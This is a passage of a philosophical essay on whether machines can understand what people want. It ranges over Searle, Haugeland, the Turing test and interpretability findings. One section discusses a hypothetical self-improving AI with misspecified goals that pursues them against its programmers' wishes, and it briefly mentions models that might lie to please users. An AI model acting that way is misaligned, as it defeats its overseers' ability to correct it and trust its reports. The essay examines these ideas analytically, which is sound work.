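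The argument works well against the claim that an abstract procedure understands. But people who say that a chatbot understood them usually mean the running system they were talking to. No neuron understands English, as Bennett and Hacker would insist. If understanding belongs to wholes, the fact that no part of a machine understands can't show that the whole machine doesn't. The American philosopher John Haugeland makes the same reply to Searle in an interview, Haugeland and Pagondiotis's *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), where he says that the man in the room is only doing the job of a computer's processor.

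That leaves the word "living" in the first premise. People have often extended words to new kinds of things. "Fly" was once a word for what birds and insects do, but now aeroplanes fly too, and a "computer" used to be a person whose job was doing sums. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* discusses a calculator nicknamed Cal. Most people would deny that Cal thinks, but they happily say that it adds and multiplies, and calculating is a mental ability. The same work points out the irony that philosophers used to deny that animals had minds because animals couldn't do mathematics, and now deny that machines have minds because machines lack the feelings and senses that animals have.

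One sensible test of whether a word extends well to a new case is whether the things we normally infer from it still hold. If we hear that an airport attendant understood a traveller's question, we expect him to cope when she rephrases it and to notice if it rests on a mistake. If a machine meets these expectations, we say something true and useful when we say it understood her. We might also expect the attendant to feel sorry for her if she misses her flight, and that inference may well fail for the machine. The word might therefore mislead people, which is a good reason to use it carefully, but that doesn't make applying it to machines a category mistake.

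Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose work Hacker draws on, thought psychological words could apply to living human beings and to things that behave like them. In his day no machine behaved much like a human being. Bennett and Hacker's followers can still insist on keeping "understands" for living beings, but that would be a decision about a word, and the traveller couldn't learn from it whether the machine can help her.

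### Sharing a life

Wittgenstein also observed that nobody could intend to play chess if the game didn't exist. In the same way, nobody could want to be a best man, or to avoid losing face in front of the in-laws, without weddings and families. Weddings and families belong to what he called a form of life, and he thought that we wouldn't understand even a talking lion, because we don't share its life. This suggests a different argument:

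1. Many wants make sense only within activities that people share.
2. To grasp an activity is to know how to take part in it. A description isn't enough, however long it is.
3. Taking part requires a body, needs and an upbringing fairly similar to those of the other people involved.
4. Machines have none of these.

So machines can't grasp such wants.

Haugeland gives some support for the second premise. Knowing how to knit, ride a bicycle or eat with a knife and fork doesn't seem to consist of having the right beliefs. Someone could read every book about cycling and still be unable to ride. Haugeland thought that such know-how is much more fundamental than these examples suggest, and that people master even the words they reason with as a kind of skill.

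Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who criticised AI research for decades, made the body central to his case. In *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*, he suggested that detached, logical thinking might grow out of a more basic, involved kind of intelligence and depend on it for guidance. He noticed that computers were brilliant at abstract logic, which people had thought uniquely human, but bad at recognising patterns, which animals can do. He thought people differ from machines in having an involved, material body that moves itself around.

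At the time, the failures of computers seemed to support him. In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel asked how a program could translate "The box was in the pen" into a language with different words for a playpen and a fountain pen. A human translator knows that a box won't normally fit inside a fountain pen. Haugeland explains that a program could store the sizes of these things, but it would also have to work out that size was the relevant fact. Checking every combination of facts would take far too long. And if the previous sentence was "They never found the microfilm", the box might be tiny and the pen a fountain pen. Haugeland says that researchers struggled with this problem for at least a generation, with results that were "never better than dismal".

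Wants raise the same difficulty. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of course notes on Haugeland, describes a man who lies down in the middle of a road. He might be very tired, he might be protesting against heavy lorries, or he might think he is a strip of asphalt. The right explanation depends on what else he believes. If he thinks he is in his bedroom, he is probably just tired. Anyone who has lived among people will dismiss the asphalt theory without going through a list of facts about asphalt.

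Current language models easily interpret sentences like Bar-Hillel's. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, defends Haugeland but accepts that today's statistical systems meet challenges that defeated older ones. Developers achieved this mostly by training models on what people had written, without giving them bodies. Defenders of Dreyfus and Haugeland can therefore no longer point to the failures that made the case so persuasive, and have to argue that a machine can interpret "pen" correctly without grasping the activities that pens belong to. That is plausible for cycling, since a model that gives excellent advice about balance can't ride a bicycle, but knowing what a nervous learner wants from the advice is a different skill from riding.

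People also understand what others want without having shared their lives. A midwife with no children can tell what a woman in labour wants, and a historian can work out why a medieval monk wanted a saint's finger bone. The midwife has been in pain, though, and the historian has wanted protection from something, so sharing a life is a matter of degree, and nobody has said how much is enough. A model trained on an enormous written record of human activities has some connection with those activities, though only at second hand.

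Engineers could try to supply a missing body, but Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that machines lack accountability, which no improvement in design could supply. When someone tells the traveller that her flight leaves from Terminal B, other people can challenge the statement and ask for reasons, and the speaker may have to answer for it if it is wrong. A language model can produce the same sentence, but only people judge whether it is correct and are accountable for what follows. Fenoglio argues that attributing agency or sentience to such a system is a category mistake. More powerful models can't change this, because being accountable is a position within a human practice and no test of ability could detect it.

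This is a good account of responsibility. An airline whose chatbot sends a passenger to the wrong terminal shouldn't be able to blame the chatbot. The account is much less convincing as a reason to deny that machines understand wants, and Fenoglio treats whether they understand as a secondary question. Suppose a two-year-old sees her father standing at a closed cupboard with his arms full, and opens the door for him. She has grasped what he wants, although nobody would hold her to a promise. Fenoglio also leaves open whether future institutions could give machines a position of this kind, in which case it wouldn't belong only to persons.

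### Why it might matter that computers don't care

Haugeland's best-known argument is about caring. In an essay of 1979, which Lemelin quotes, he wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." The argument can be put like this:

1. To understand what someone wants, one often has to see why it matters to them.
2. Only a being to whom things matter can see why something matters to another.
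3. Nothing matters to a computer.

So there are many wants that a computer can't understand.

The Lancaster notes retell several of Haugeland's examples, including one about a friend whose pet white rat followed her around campus. A dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that almost any movement might have crushed it. "Very sheepishly", she let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", which variously suggest that a person is simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland thought that a translator could choose the right one only by seeing that the scene was embarrassing, which would require a sense of self that an awkward moment could threaten.

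Another example is a fable by Aesop. A farmer's son steps on a snake, which bites and kills him. The farmer cuts off the snake's tail, and the snake bites his animals until the farm is nearly ruined. The farmer then brings it sweets and suggests that, since they are now even, they should forget what happened and be friends. The snake refuses because the farmer will never forget his son and the snake will never forget its tail. A reader who has never lost anything might think the farmer's offer was sensible.

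These examples no longer show that machines will make mistakes. A current chatbot will normally pick the bashful word for the rat story, and it can explain what is wrong with the farmer's offer. Haugeland's defenders can say that it gets these things right by relying on other people's experience, since human writing is full of embarrassment and grief. Similarly, a colour-blind electrician whose colleagues have labelled the wires can connect the red one correctly every time without knowing what red looks like. We might still disagree about how much he is missing.

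Following the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, Lemelin argues that care is a condition for having any understanding at all. He criticises what he calls additive views, on which engineers could make a system understand by giving it a bigger network, more senses or some special feature. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), which also draws on Heidegger, argues that without care, AI systems can't question whether optimisation is appropriate or challenge their own goals.

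Haugeland thought that people can refuse to follow a rule, whereas a computer can't refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority. That is hard to reconcile with chatbots telling users that a target is badly chosen, or criticising the way their own developers trained them, though their training may be what makes them do so. Haugeland called the suggestion that a person's conscience is just another high-priority rule "absurd, and even vile", but that gives a functionalist no reason to agree with him.

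His better argument concerns the possibility of being wrong. A thought can be about something only if it can be right or wrong about it, and the thing itself must determine which. Scientists risk being wrong because their theories rule out some results, and they do careful experiments that might produce those results anyway. Haugeland says astrologers don't take this risk. But when a theory and a result conflict, nothing will come of it unless somebody gives a damn. Scientists usually find a way to resolve the conflict, but when they can't, they have to face the possibility of giving up the whole theory. Haugeland concluded that thoughts can be about things in their own right only where someone is prepared to take responsibility in these ways.

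Something similar applies to understanding what someone wants. Suppose an attendant thinks the traveller wants to go to Terminal B. He hears her say she is on flight 718 and knows that this flight leaves from Terminal C, but the mismatch doesn't bother him. We would hardly say he was trying to understand her. But he lacks a concern to get it right, which is different from kindness.

### The Catholic form of the view

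The Catholic Church combines parts of all three arguments. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note by the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education, rejects the assumption that "intelligence" means the same thing in people and in AI. According to the note, human intelligence belongs to the whole person, while in AI the word refers only to producing suitable responses, however the system arrives at them. The Vatican concludes that AI can perform tasks but can't think, and it counts "semantic understanding" among the distinctly human capacities.

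The note bases this on a religious view that intelligence is a gift from God and a person is a unity of body and soul. But some of its reasons don't depend on faith. Human intelligence develops through a body and a personal history, and people can learn from an illness, an embrace of reconciliation or a sunset. The Vatican holds that no device working only with data can measure up to such experiences, so AI can't offer the same "fullness of understanding". It also denies that any AI application can genuinely experience empathy, which in its view includes welcoming another person as different from oneself and grasping the meaning of even their silences.

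Pope Leo XIV has since issued an encyclical, a papal letter that carries more authority than such a note. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence.

*Antiqua et Nova* also quotes St Paul's remark that if he understands all mysteries but does not have love, he is nothing. Paul ranks love above understanding, but he supposes that someone could understand a great deal without love.

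### The swindler and the torturer

Swindlers and torturers can be very good at reading their victims' wants without sharing those wants or wishing to satisfy them. To deceive a lonely widower, a swindler has to know that the man wants company, is ashamed of wanting it, and will be suspicious of anyone who offers it too quickly. A torturer has to know what a prisoner dreads most. Perhaps the prisoner could bear any pain himself but not the sound of his daughter's voice from the next room.

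Haugeland's second premise, that only a being to whom things matter can see why something matters to another, therefore can't require caring about the other person, though it could still require caring about something. The swindler wants money and has probably been lonely himself, and the torturer knows what it is to be afraid. Haugeland could consistently say that both understand their victims and that a computer doesn't.

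The Vatican could say the torturer lacks true empathy because he doesn't welcome the prisoner as a person. That is a reasonable way to use the word. But if empathy includes goodwill, a lack of it isn't evidence that someone has misread what another person wants.

The weaker version of the premise is hard to test on human beings. A barman who has never drunk alcohol may understand a customer's craving, and a mountain guide with no fear of heights may know what a terrified climber needs to hear. Each lacks one feeling but cares about plenty of other things. Since everyone who reads other people's wants well also cares about something, we can't learn from human examples whether caring is necessary or just always present in creatures like us. Machines may be the first things to read wants well without caring about anything. But if they do, Haugeland's defenders will say that this isn't yet understanding,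 so the machines won't settle the question by themselves.

The swindler does settle a more practical question. However well someone understands what you want, you can't conclude that they are on your side.

### The genie that knows but doesn't care

People who work on AI safety have long worried about machines for the same reason. In 2013 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California published an essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He was replying to people who thought that a very intelligent machine would be more or less automatically safe. They argued that a machine too stupid to see what we meant would be too stupid to be dangerous, and that we could just tell a clever enough one to do what we meant.

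Bensinger imagines someone who asks a superintelligent machine to fulfil their values and ends up sitting in a heap of ashes. The machine knows what the person meant and isn't malicious, but it has a different goal, so it doesn't "care" about what the person wanted. In Bensinger's sense, a system cares about an outcome if it chooses its actions to bring that outcome about, whether or not it has feelings.

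He explains how this could happen. Programmers write an early version of the machine, which he calls the seed, and give it a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes. They don't fully understand human values, so they get the rule slightly wrong. The seed then improves itself until it understands people better than they understand themselves. But it uses this understanding to pursue the goal it already has, even if it knows the programmers would be horrified.

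Bensinger argues that programmers can't solve the problem by telling the seed to adopt the right values once it is clever enough to work out what they are. They would have to put that instruction into the seed's code too, and to write it they would have to specify what counts as the right values, which they don't know how to do.

A MIRI research agenda, which Matthew Barnett quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), compares this with human evolution. In a loose sense, natural selection intended sex to be pleasurable for the sake of reproduction. People who learn this don't decide that contraception is abhorrent, because understanding the process that produced them doesn't change what they want.

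Bensinger's argument shows that a machine could understand our wants without adopting them. It doesn't show that this will happen. It is also about a machine that starts with a hand-written goal and comes to understand people later, and developers don't build language models that way.

### What language models changed

Barnett argued that language models had solved part of the problem, or were about to. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people intended when this differed from what they literally said. Barnett agreed that MIRI's researchers had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values, and that getting a machine to care about those values was a separate problem. But he thought there was another problem in between: specifying the values in a form that people could check and use. A machine might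 understand what is good and keep quiet about it, or lie. By contrast, anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good or bad and get an answer nearly as good as an ordinary person's.

MIRI's researchers had often said that specifying values would be hard. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, wrote about someone who wants to save their mother from a building and wishes for her to be further from its centre. A genie could grant that wish and leave her horribly burned. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, discussed Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at a task like filling a cauldron, so he thought MIRI should be more optimistic than before.

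Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the stories about wishes were meant to show that human values are complicated, and that it is much harder to get something complicated into a machine's preferences than into its predictions. Barnett answered that he hadn't made the claim Yudkowsky was attacking.

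Another critic compared asking GPT-4 what is good to dialling a random telephone number and asking whoever picks up. Such a machine would be easy to build but wouldn't bring anyone much closer to a safe superintelligence. Some of Barnett's supporters thought the comparison unfair because a stranger on the telephone is slow and knows very little about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system that makes it.

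Barnett's strongest point is about timing. He suspected that MIRI had expected machines to understand ordinary language only just before they reached human-level general intelligence, too late for this to help. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that they hadn't expected such good language abilities so early. In Bensinger's story, the machine has its goal before it has the understanding, but developers can use what a language model already understands about people when they train it to behave well. That removes one reason for expecting the genie's goals to be wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that the training will work, because a model may know what people want and still not act on it.

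Some people in the discussion also asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and had none of its own. Vojta Kovarik, who largely agreed with MIRI, thought that language models already cared about our preferences, and that the hard part was making powerful systems care robustly, so that their concern would survive unfamiliar situations and much more pressure, and no other aim could override it. Kovarik said it would be encouraging if developers could, without separate filters, make models that users couldn't trick into breaking their rules. This framing of the disagreement is more useful because people can test whether a model keeps to its rules without first agreeing on what caring is.

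### What caring could still add

Suppose two airport attendants both know that a traveller's flight has moved, but only one tells her. They understand her equally well but differ in whether they care if she catches her plane.

Caring about a person can also affect how much one learns about them. The swindler learns what he needs to get the widower's money. If the widower mentions that he would like to hear from his grandson, a friend would ask about it, but the swindler has no reason to. Over the years the friend will probably come to understand him better. But a swindler who had a use for the same facts could learn them too.

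A system that cared about something, even if not about the person, could still have a reason to notice when it had misread someone and to correct the mistake. Training gives machines at least a substitute for this caring, because errors lead to changes in the model. Haugeland would say that a substitute isn't enough, because nothing is at stake for the machine. If he is right, the difference between caring and its substitute should matter most where nobody has specified what counts as a mistake.

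A being that cares about things also knows firsthand what it is like to have something to lose. This hardly matters to someone who needs directions to Terminal C, but it may matter a great deal to the widower, who might want to talk to somebody who has been lonely too. A machine could understand that he wants this and still be unable to give it to him.

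## The argument that understanding is a matter of what a system can do

Many philosophers and computer scientists judge whether a system understands by what it can do. We say that an airport attendant understands travellers because of what he can do for them, and these thinkers see no good reason to deny that a machine understands if it can do the same. They therefore reject Searle's and Haugeland's views, which allow that a machine could handle every request perfectly without understanding any of them.

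### Turing's game

The British mathematician Alan Turing began a 1950 paper with the question "Can machines think?" but soon dropped it as too vague to be worth discussing. If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", he wrote, an opinion poll could settle it, which he thought absurd. He proposed replacing the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the person. If interrogators can't reliably pick out the person, the machine passes.

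Because the answers are typed, the interrogator can't judge by looks or voice, but can still ask about almost anything, from poetry to chess. Turing expected the objection that a machine might pass without having any thoughts. He answered that we can't observe other people's thoughts either, and politely assume that they think.

He also predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game with 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. Each interrogator had five minutes to message a person and a machine side by side. The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Some of the models also had instructions to play a character, a nerdy and introverted 19-year-old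 who liked video games, used slang and mostly replied in fewer than five words. Across 1,023 games, interrogators took the machine for the human this often:

| Machine | All games | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, in character | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, in character | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
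| GPT-4o | 21% | 17% | 25% |

When GPT-4.5 played the teenager, interrogators picked the real person only 27% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. They usually spotted ELIZA, so they weren't guessing throughout.

It is less clear what GPT-4.5 is good at. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a witness was human. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was unpleasant, and one explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude". Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests how humanlike a machine seems, which is not the same as how intelligent it is. They add that style alone can't explain the wins, since the machine had to seem more human than the real person in the other window.

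The teenager would do an airport attendant's job very badly. A model that gave the traveller full and correct directions in good English would help her more, but it would probably lose the game. Turing accepted that a machine might think so differently from us that it would fail. Passing is therefore better evidence that a system understands than failing is that it doesn't, though this pass is mostly evidence of how the system performs in short, friendly chats.

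### Wants as jobs

Functionalists say more about what would have to go on inside the machine. A clock can run on a spring, a quartz crystal or dripping water, because what makes it a clock is that it keeps time. Functionalists think a want is also defined by what it does. Heat and exercise make someone want water, and that want, together with a belief about where the water is, sends them to the kitchen. In people, a brain state does this job. On this view, if a state of a computer did the same job, it would be a want too.

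Wants and beliefs guide action only in combination. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defined each in terms of the other. To want something is to be inclined to do whatever would help to get it if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be inclined to do whatever would satisfy one's wants if that belief and one's others were true. The traveller heads for Terminal B because she wants to be on flight 718 and believes that it leaves from there, so her want alone is not enough to predict where she will go.

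A functionalist holds that a machine understands a person if some part of it tracks what she wants and believes and shapes the machine's answers accordingly. The functionalist would withdraw the claim that the machine understands her if an inspection of its internals found no part that did this.

### Treating something as if it had a mind

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett cared less about what happens inside a system. Suppose you are playing chess against a computer and you attack its queen with a pawn. You could predict its reply by tracing the current through every transistor, which Dennett called taking the physical stance, or by working through its program by hand, which he called taking the design stance. Either would take far too long. But you could also assume that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and has noticed your pawn. It may have thirty legal moves, and within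 a few seconds you would expect one of the few that save the queen or win something as valuable in return. You would nearly always be right.

Dennett called this the intentional stance. He held that a system has beliefs and wants if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as though it had them, and if we couldn't predict it nearly as easily in another way. In his view, there is no further fact about whether the computer *really* wants to save its queen. We gain almost nothing by saying that a thermostat wants the room to be warm, since knowing that it turns the heating on below 20 degrees lets us predict just as much.

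The stance also lets us predict mistakes. If an airport chatbot relies on a departures board that is an hour out of date, we can expect it to believe that flight 718 leaves from Terminal B and to send the traveller there. Once someone updates the board, it should send her to Terminal C. If it kept telling some people B and others C for no reason we could find, the stance would have failed, and Dennett's followers would count that as evidence against the chatbot having beliefs about terminals.

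A good attendant takes the same stance towards the traveller, since he uses what she seems to want and believe to work out where she will go and what she would like to hear. Whether a machine can work out what she wants is therefore a different question from whether it has wants itself. It might predict people very well even if nobody could predict its behaviour by treating it as having wants.

### The machine that stores every conversation

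In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to show that giving good answers isn't enough for intelligence. A conversation of limited length can go only a finite number of ways, so programmers could in principle list every sequence of messages that a person could type in an hour and write a sensible reply to each. The machine would find the conversation so far in the list and print the next reply. It would pass Turing's test, and the intentional stance would predict its behavior perfectly. But Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that the intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.

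Nobody could build it, because there are too many possible conversations. Jones and Bergen limited messages to 300 characters. Even with only 26 letters and a space, there are 27³⁰⁰ (about 10⁴²⁹) messages of that length, while the observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Leaving out the gibberish doesn't help much. If the interrogator has just a thousand sensible things to say at each turn, thirty turns produce 10⁹⁰ different conversations.

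Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. If it is, understanding can't simply be giving the right answers. The answers may still be excellent evidence of understanding, because any machine small enough to build must produce many of them in some way other than looking them up. A real list, such as the table of falling times discussed earlier, fails when someone asks about a time it doesn't contain. Chen and colleagues cite the philosopher James Woodward's idea that grasping a system comes down to being able to answer "What if things had been different?" Such questions would expose any real look-up table, but not Block's, which contains every answer by stipulation.

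Most functionalists can agree with Block about his machine, since they care about what happens between the question and the answer. Suppose flight 718 moves to Terminal C. In a properly organised system, changing one state changes what the system says about the shuttle bus, whether there is time for coffee, and anything else that depends on the terminal. Nothing in Block's machine represents the terminal, so the programmers would have to find and rewrite an astronomical number of separate replies.

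Pelczar argues in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* that a system whose input-output architecture is comparable to a human brain's has what is needed for a conscious, intelligent mind, whatever internal structure supports that architecture. This view is hard to refute by example because the examples are all imaginary and people react to them differently.

### Going the whole hog

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend a much bolder claim than their earlier one about how machines can use names. Their Whole Hog Thesis is that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" that believes things, wants things, makes plans and acts on them.

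They start from what they consider plain observations. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you. If you ask it to plan a weekend in Paris, it understands the request and suggests what to do and in what order. They then argue that mental abilities are linked. Anything that understands English questions knows what English words mean. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows about the topic, and anything that knows things believes them. Answering is an action, actions have intentions behind them, and having an intention means having a goal. So anyone who accepts that ChatGPT answered the question about France will end up accepting that it has nearly all the other mental abilities too.

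Cappelen and Dever argue that we find out what people know mainly from their answers, which is why teachers set exams. They think that anyone who says a chatbot can answer a question about Spain without knowing anything about Spain has to give a reason for treating its answers differently from a person's.

Cappelen and Dever deny being functionalists. They claim that the right behaviour is strong evidence of understanding, not that it amounts to understanding. If we find Jones holding a knife over a corpse, we conclude that he is the murderer, even though we can imagine an innocent man in his position. Similarly, they think Searle's room and Block's machine show only that the evidence *could* mislead us, which we already knew. To do better, a sceptic must find some feature that people have and these imaginary systems lack, then show that nothing can have a mind without it and that language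 models lack it. Cappelen and Dever say they would count that as a genuine argument against them.

Cappelen and Dever also attack two common ways of dismissing language models. The first is to say that a model is "just autocomplete", which they compare to saying that a hundred-dollar bill is just dyed cotton and linen. The description may be accurate, but it takes a further argument to show that the model is nothing more. Keller and Eisenmann likewise deny that a simple training objective implies an absence of cognition. The second dismissal treats silly mistakes as proof that a model has no mind, but small children make plenty of silly mistakes too. Cappelen and Dever imagine aliens with perfect memories who conclude that humans have no minds because humans can't say what happened 742 days ago.

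These replies are good, but Cappelen and Dever's positive case depends on how well people detect minds. They put our reliability at well over 99%, since we hardly ever talk to a refrigerator as if it had opinions or mistake a person for furniture. The chatbot ELIZA fooled people only briefly. In one case they mention, a vice-president exchanged messages with it without knowing it was a program, and called the conversation ridiculous after four of its replies.

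But we built up this record when almost everything that could hold a conversation was a person. Developers have trained language models on an enormous amount of human writing, so the models would probably sound like people with minds even if they had none. Similarly, if Jones turns out to be an actor on a film set, the knife is much weaker evidence. According to *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphising assumptions, which is another reason to give them less weight. What Cappelen and Dever call observations are still evidence, but weaker than the same behaviour would be in a person.

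### Starting from theories of mind

Goldstein and Levinstein go about it the other way round. They take existing theories of what it is to represent something and ask whether language models meet their conditions. Take a state inside a system that is supposed to represent cats. Different philosophers have required that

- it carries information about cats,
- it affects what the system does,
- it takes part in reasoning that makes sense by everyday standards,
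- its relations to other states mirror relations in the world, as when the state for red is more like the one for orange than the one for yellow,
- it came about through a process of selection, as the eyes of animals did.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy all five. They count training as a kind of selection, because it keeps whatever reduces errors. In reply to Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment, they argue that scientists have learned a lot about things too small to see from their visible effects, and that a clever enough octopus could likewise form hypotheses about what on the islands was producing the messages.

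Having beliefs and wants takes more than this, because they must also guide action. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on this point suggestive but inconclusive. A coding agent, which is a language model with access to files and tools, can break a large job into parts, write the code, run tests and change its plan when they fail. It is natural to say that the agent believes the fault is in a certain file and wants the tests to pass. But the user supplies the goal, and agents often start each session with no memory of the last one, although some products now keep notes.

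They think the most serious threat comes from instability. Slightly rewording a request can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which makes it hard to see the behaviour as serving any steady goal. They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with its own goal, such as beating you at chess or writing you a poem. Or perhaps the model has one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. The second reply is risky. Unless we can find out what the model believes by looking inside it, we could explain every failed prediction by saying that it was lying, and no behaviour could count against its having beliefs.

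### Understanding some things and faking others

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a debate over whether language models have human-like capacities or succeed through shallow pattern matching. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, think both can be true of the same model. Their evidence comes from mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers examine and alter a network's internal activity to learn how it produces its answers. They define understanding as grasping connections and distinguish three levels of it.

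At the lowest level, which they call conceptual understanding, a model connects the different appearances of one thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity, known as a feature, that represented the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to the bridge's name, descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", mentions in other languages and photographs. It was most active only for that bridge, so it didn't represent bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked about Claude's physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature helps determine what the model says, although researchers still disagree about how reliably their methods identify a model's own features.

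The next level is state-of-the-world understanding, in which a model connects things to facts about them and keeps track as the facts change. The main evidence comes from the board game Othello. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the whole line, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square. Researchers trained a small language model only on such lists, without showing it a board or the rules. It learned to produce legal moves, even in games from the quarter of possible games that the researchers had held back from training. A second program, called a probe, read the contents of the squares from the model's internal activity with an error rate as low as 1.7%. When the researchers altered this activity so that a disc changed colour, the model made moves that were legal only on the altered board.

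One of the researchers compared the Othello model to a crow that sits outside a window, listens to two people call out their moves, and then starts calling out legal moves itself. On its perch are two kinds of seeds, laid out like the discs on the board. If you rearrange the seeds, the crow's next call fits the new arrangement. It would then be strange to insist that the crow was only repeating sounds. But Othello is a simple game with clear rules, and towards the end of a game the model seems to rely less on its representation of the board and more on shortcuts.

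The highest kind is principled understanding, in which a model finds the rule that connects many facts. Researchers gave a small network examples of addition on a loop of 113 numbers, where counting starts again at 0 after 112. On this loop, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The network soon got all the training examples right but almost all other sums wrong, so it had evidently memorised the examples. After around 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get the unseen sums right too.

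It had learned to add by turning circles. Each number becomes an angle, so that 113 steps make one full turn, and the network adds two numbers by combining their angles. It never has to subtract 113, because a turn of 126 steps ends in the same place as a turn of 13. To choose an answer to $a + b$, it gives each candidate $c$ a score:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

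Each $k$ is the speed of a different circle. The right answer, 13, gets the highest possible score, 1, on every circle. On the slowest circle, where $k = 1$, the wrong answer 12 gets 0.998, which is almost as high. On a circle thirty times as fast, 12 would get about −0.1, but 28 would get 0.99. The network adds up the scores from five circles, which gives 13 clearly the highest total. The researchers switched off parts of the network at different stages of training and found that it first memorised answers, then built this method, and finally lost the memorised answers it no longer needed.

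A large language model, by contrast, keeps its redundant mechanisms. Beckmann and Queloz call it a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel. To add 36 and 59, one Claude model estimates that the answer is about 92 while separately working out that it ends in 5. In some models, researchers have found a circuit that correctly follows the form of a logical argument, but other mechanisms can override it, so the model is less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are silly.

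According to Beckmann and Queloz, a model that gets an answer purely from memory or from a shallow shortcut hasn't understood, however good the answer is. We can't tell from the answer alone whether this has happened. People rely on shortcuts too, and an attendant who has said "left at the escalator" four hundred times today may not be thinking about anyone's journey. But he can stop and think when a traveller looks puzzled, and Beckmann and Queloz see less sign of that kind of central control in language models.

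Their best evidence, which concerns a bridge, a board game and sums, shows that training a network to predict what comes next can produce more than a store of phrases. It doesn't yet show that a model represents what its user wants.

### More than one kind of understanding

Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer proposed in 2023 that people and machines may have different kinds of understanding, each with its own strengths and weaknesses. The Santa Fe Institute, where both work, gives the example of "tickle", a word that ChatGPT can use correctly in a sentence even though it can't feel a tickle. People build their concepts from experience and use them to think about causes, whereas language models depend on statistical correlations. Mitchell said that the debate needed a new vocabulary. Krakauer compared the models to a library that is "more autonomous than an abacus" and said that we shouldn't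 confuse such a tool with understanding.

The results on Othello and addition make the line between correlations and causes harder to draw, because those networks learned from correlations and developed something like a model of the board and a method for adding. Distinguishing several kinds of understanding could still be useful if they fail in different ways. For example, a person who has been lost in an airport knows how it feels and may notice when a traveller is close to tears, while a chatbot may have learned the layout of every airport in the world. If the kinds succeeded and failed in the same ways, there would be little reason to distinguish them.

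### Doing without the question

Some people think we should stop asking whether machines understand. Esposito (2025), in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, argues that recent algorithms have succeeded because programmers gave up trying to make them intelligent. Translation programs became good once programmers stopped teaching them grammar and let them look for regularities in huge amounts of multilingual text. These programs now translate from Chinese, although neither the programs nor their programmers know Chinese. Esposito thinks the intelligence comes from people, who write the training data, adjust the system and supply feedback on its answers.

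Esposito thinks the algorithms have learned to take part in communication. She relies on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that communication doesn't require people to share thoughts. The usual view is that it does, which seems to rule out a partner with no thoughts. Readers of Esposito's article won't think exactly what she thought when she wrote it, but communication succeeds if they use the article to form their own ideas. A machine can therefore be a partner in communication if people can use what it produces to work out something relevant and new.

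If people could make nothing useful of a machine's replies, Esposito would have to say that it had failed to take part in communication. Her further claim, that algorithms understand nothing of the content, can be tested against evidence about what is inside the machine. She infers it from how differently algorithms work from human minds, but the Othello model found regularities too, and in doing so it learned to keep track of a board. Her account of communication could still hold even if she is wrong about understanding, since it doesn't depend on what is inside the machine.

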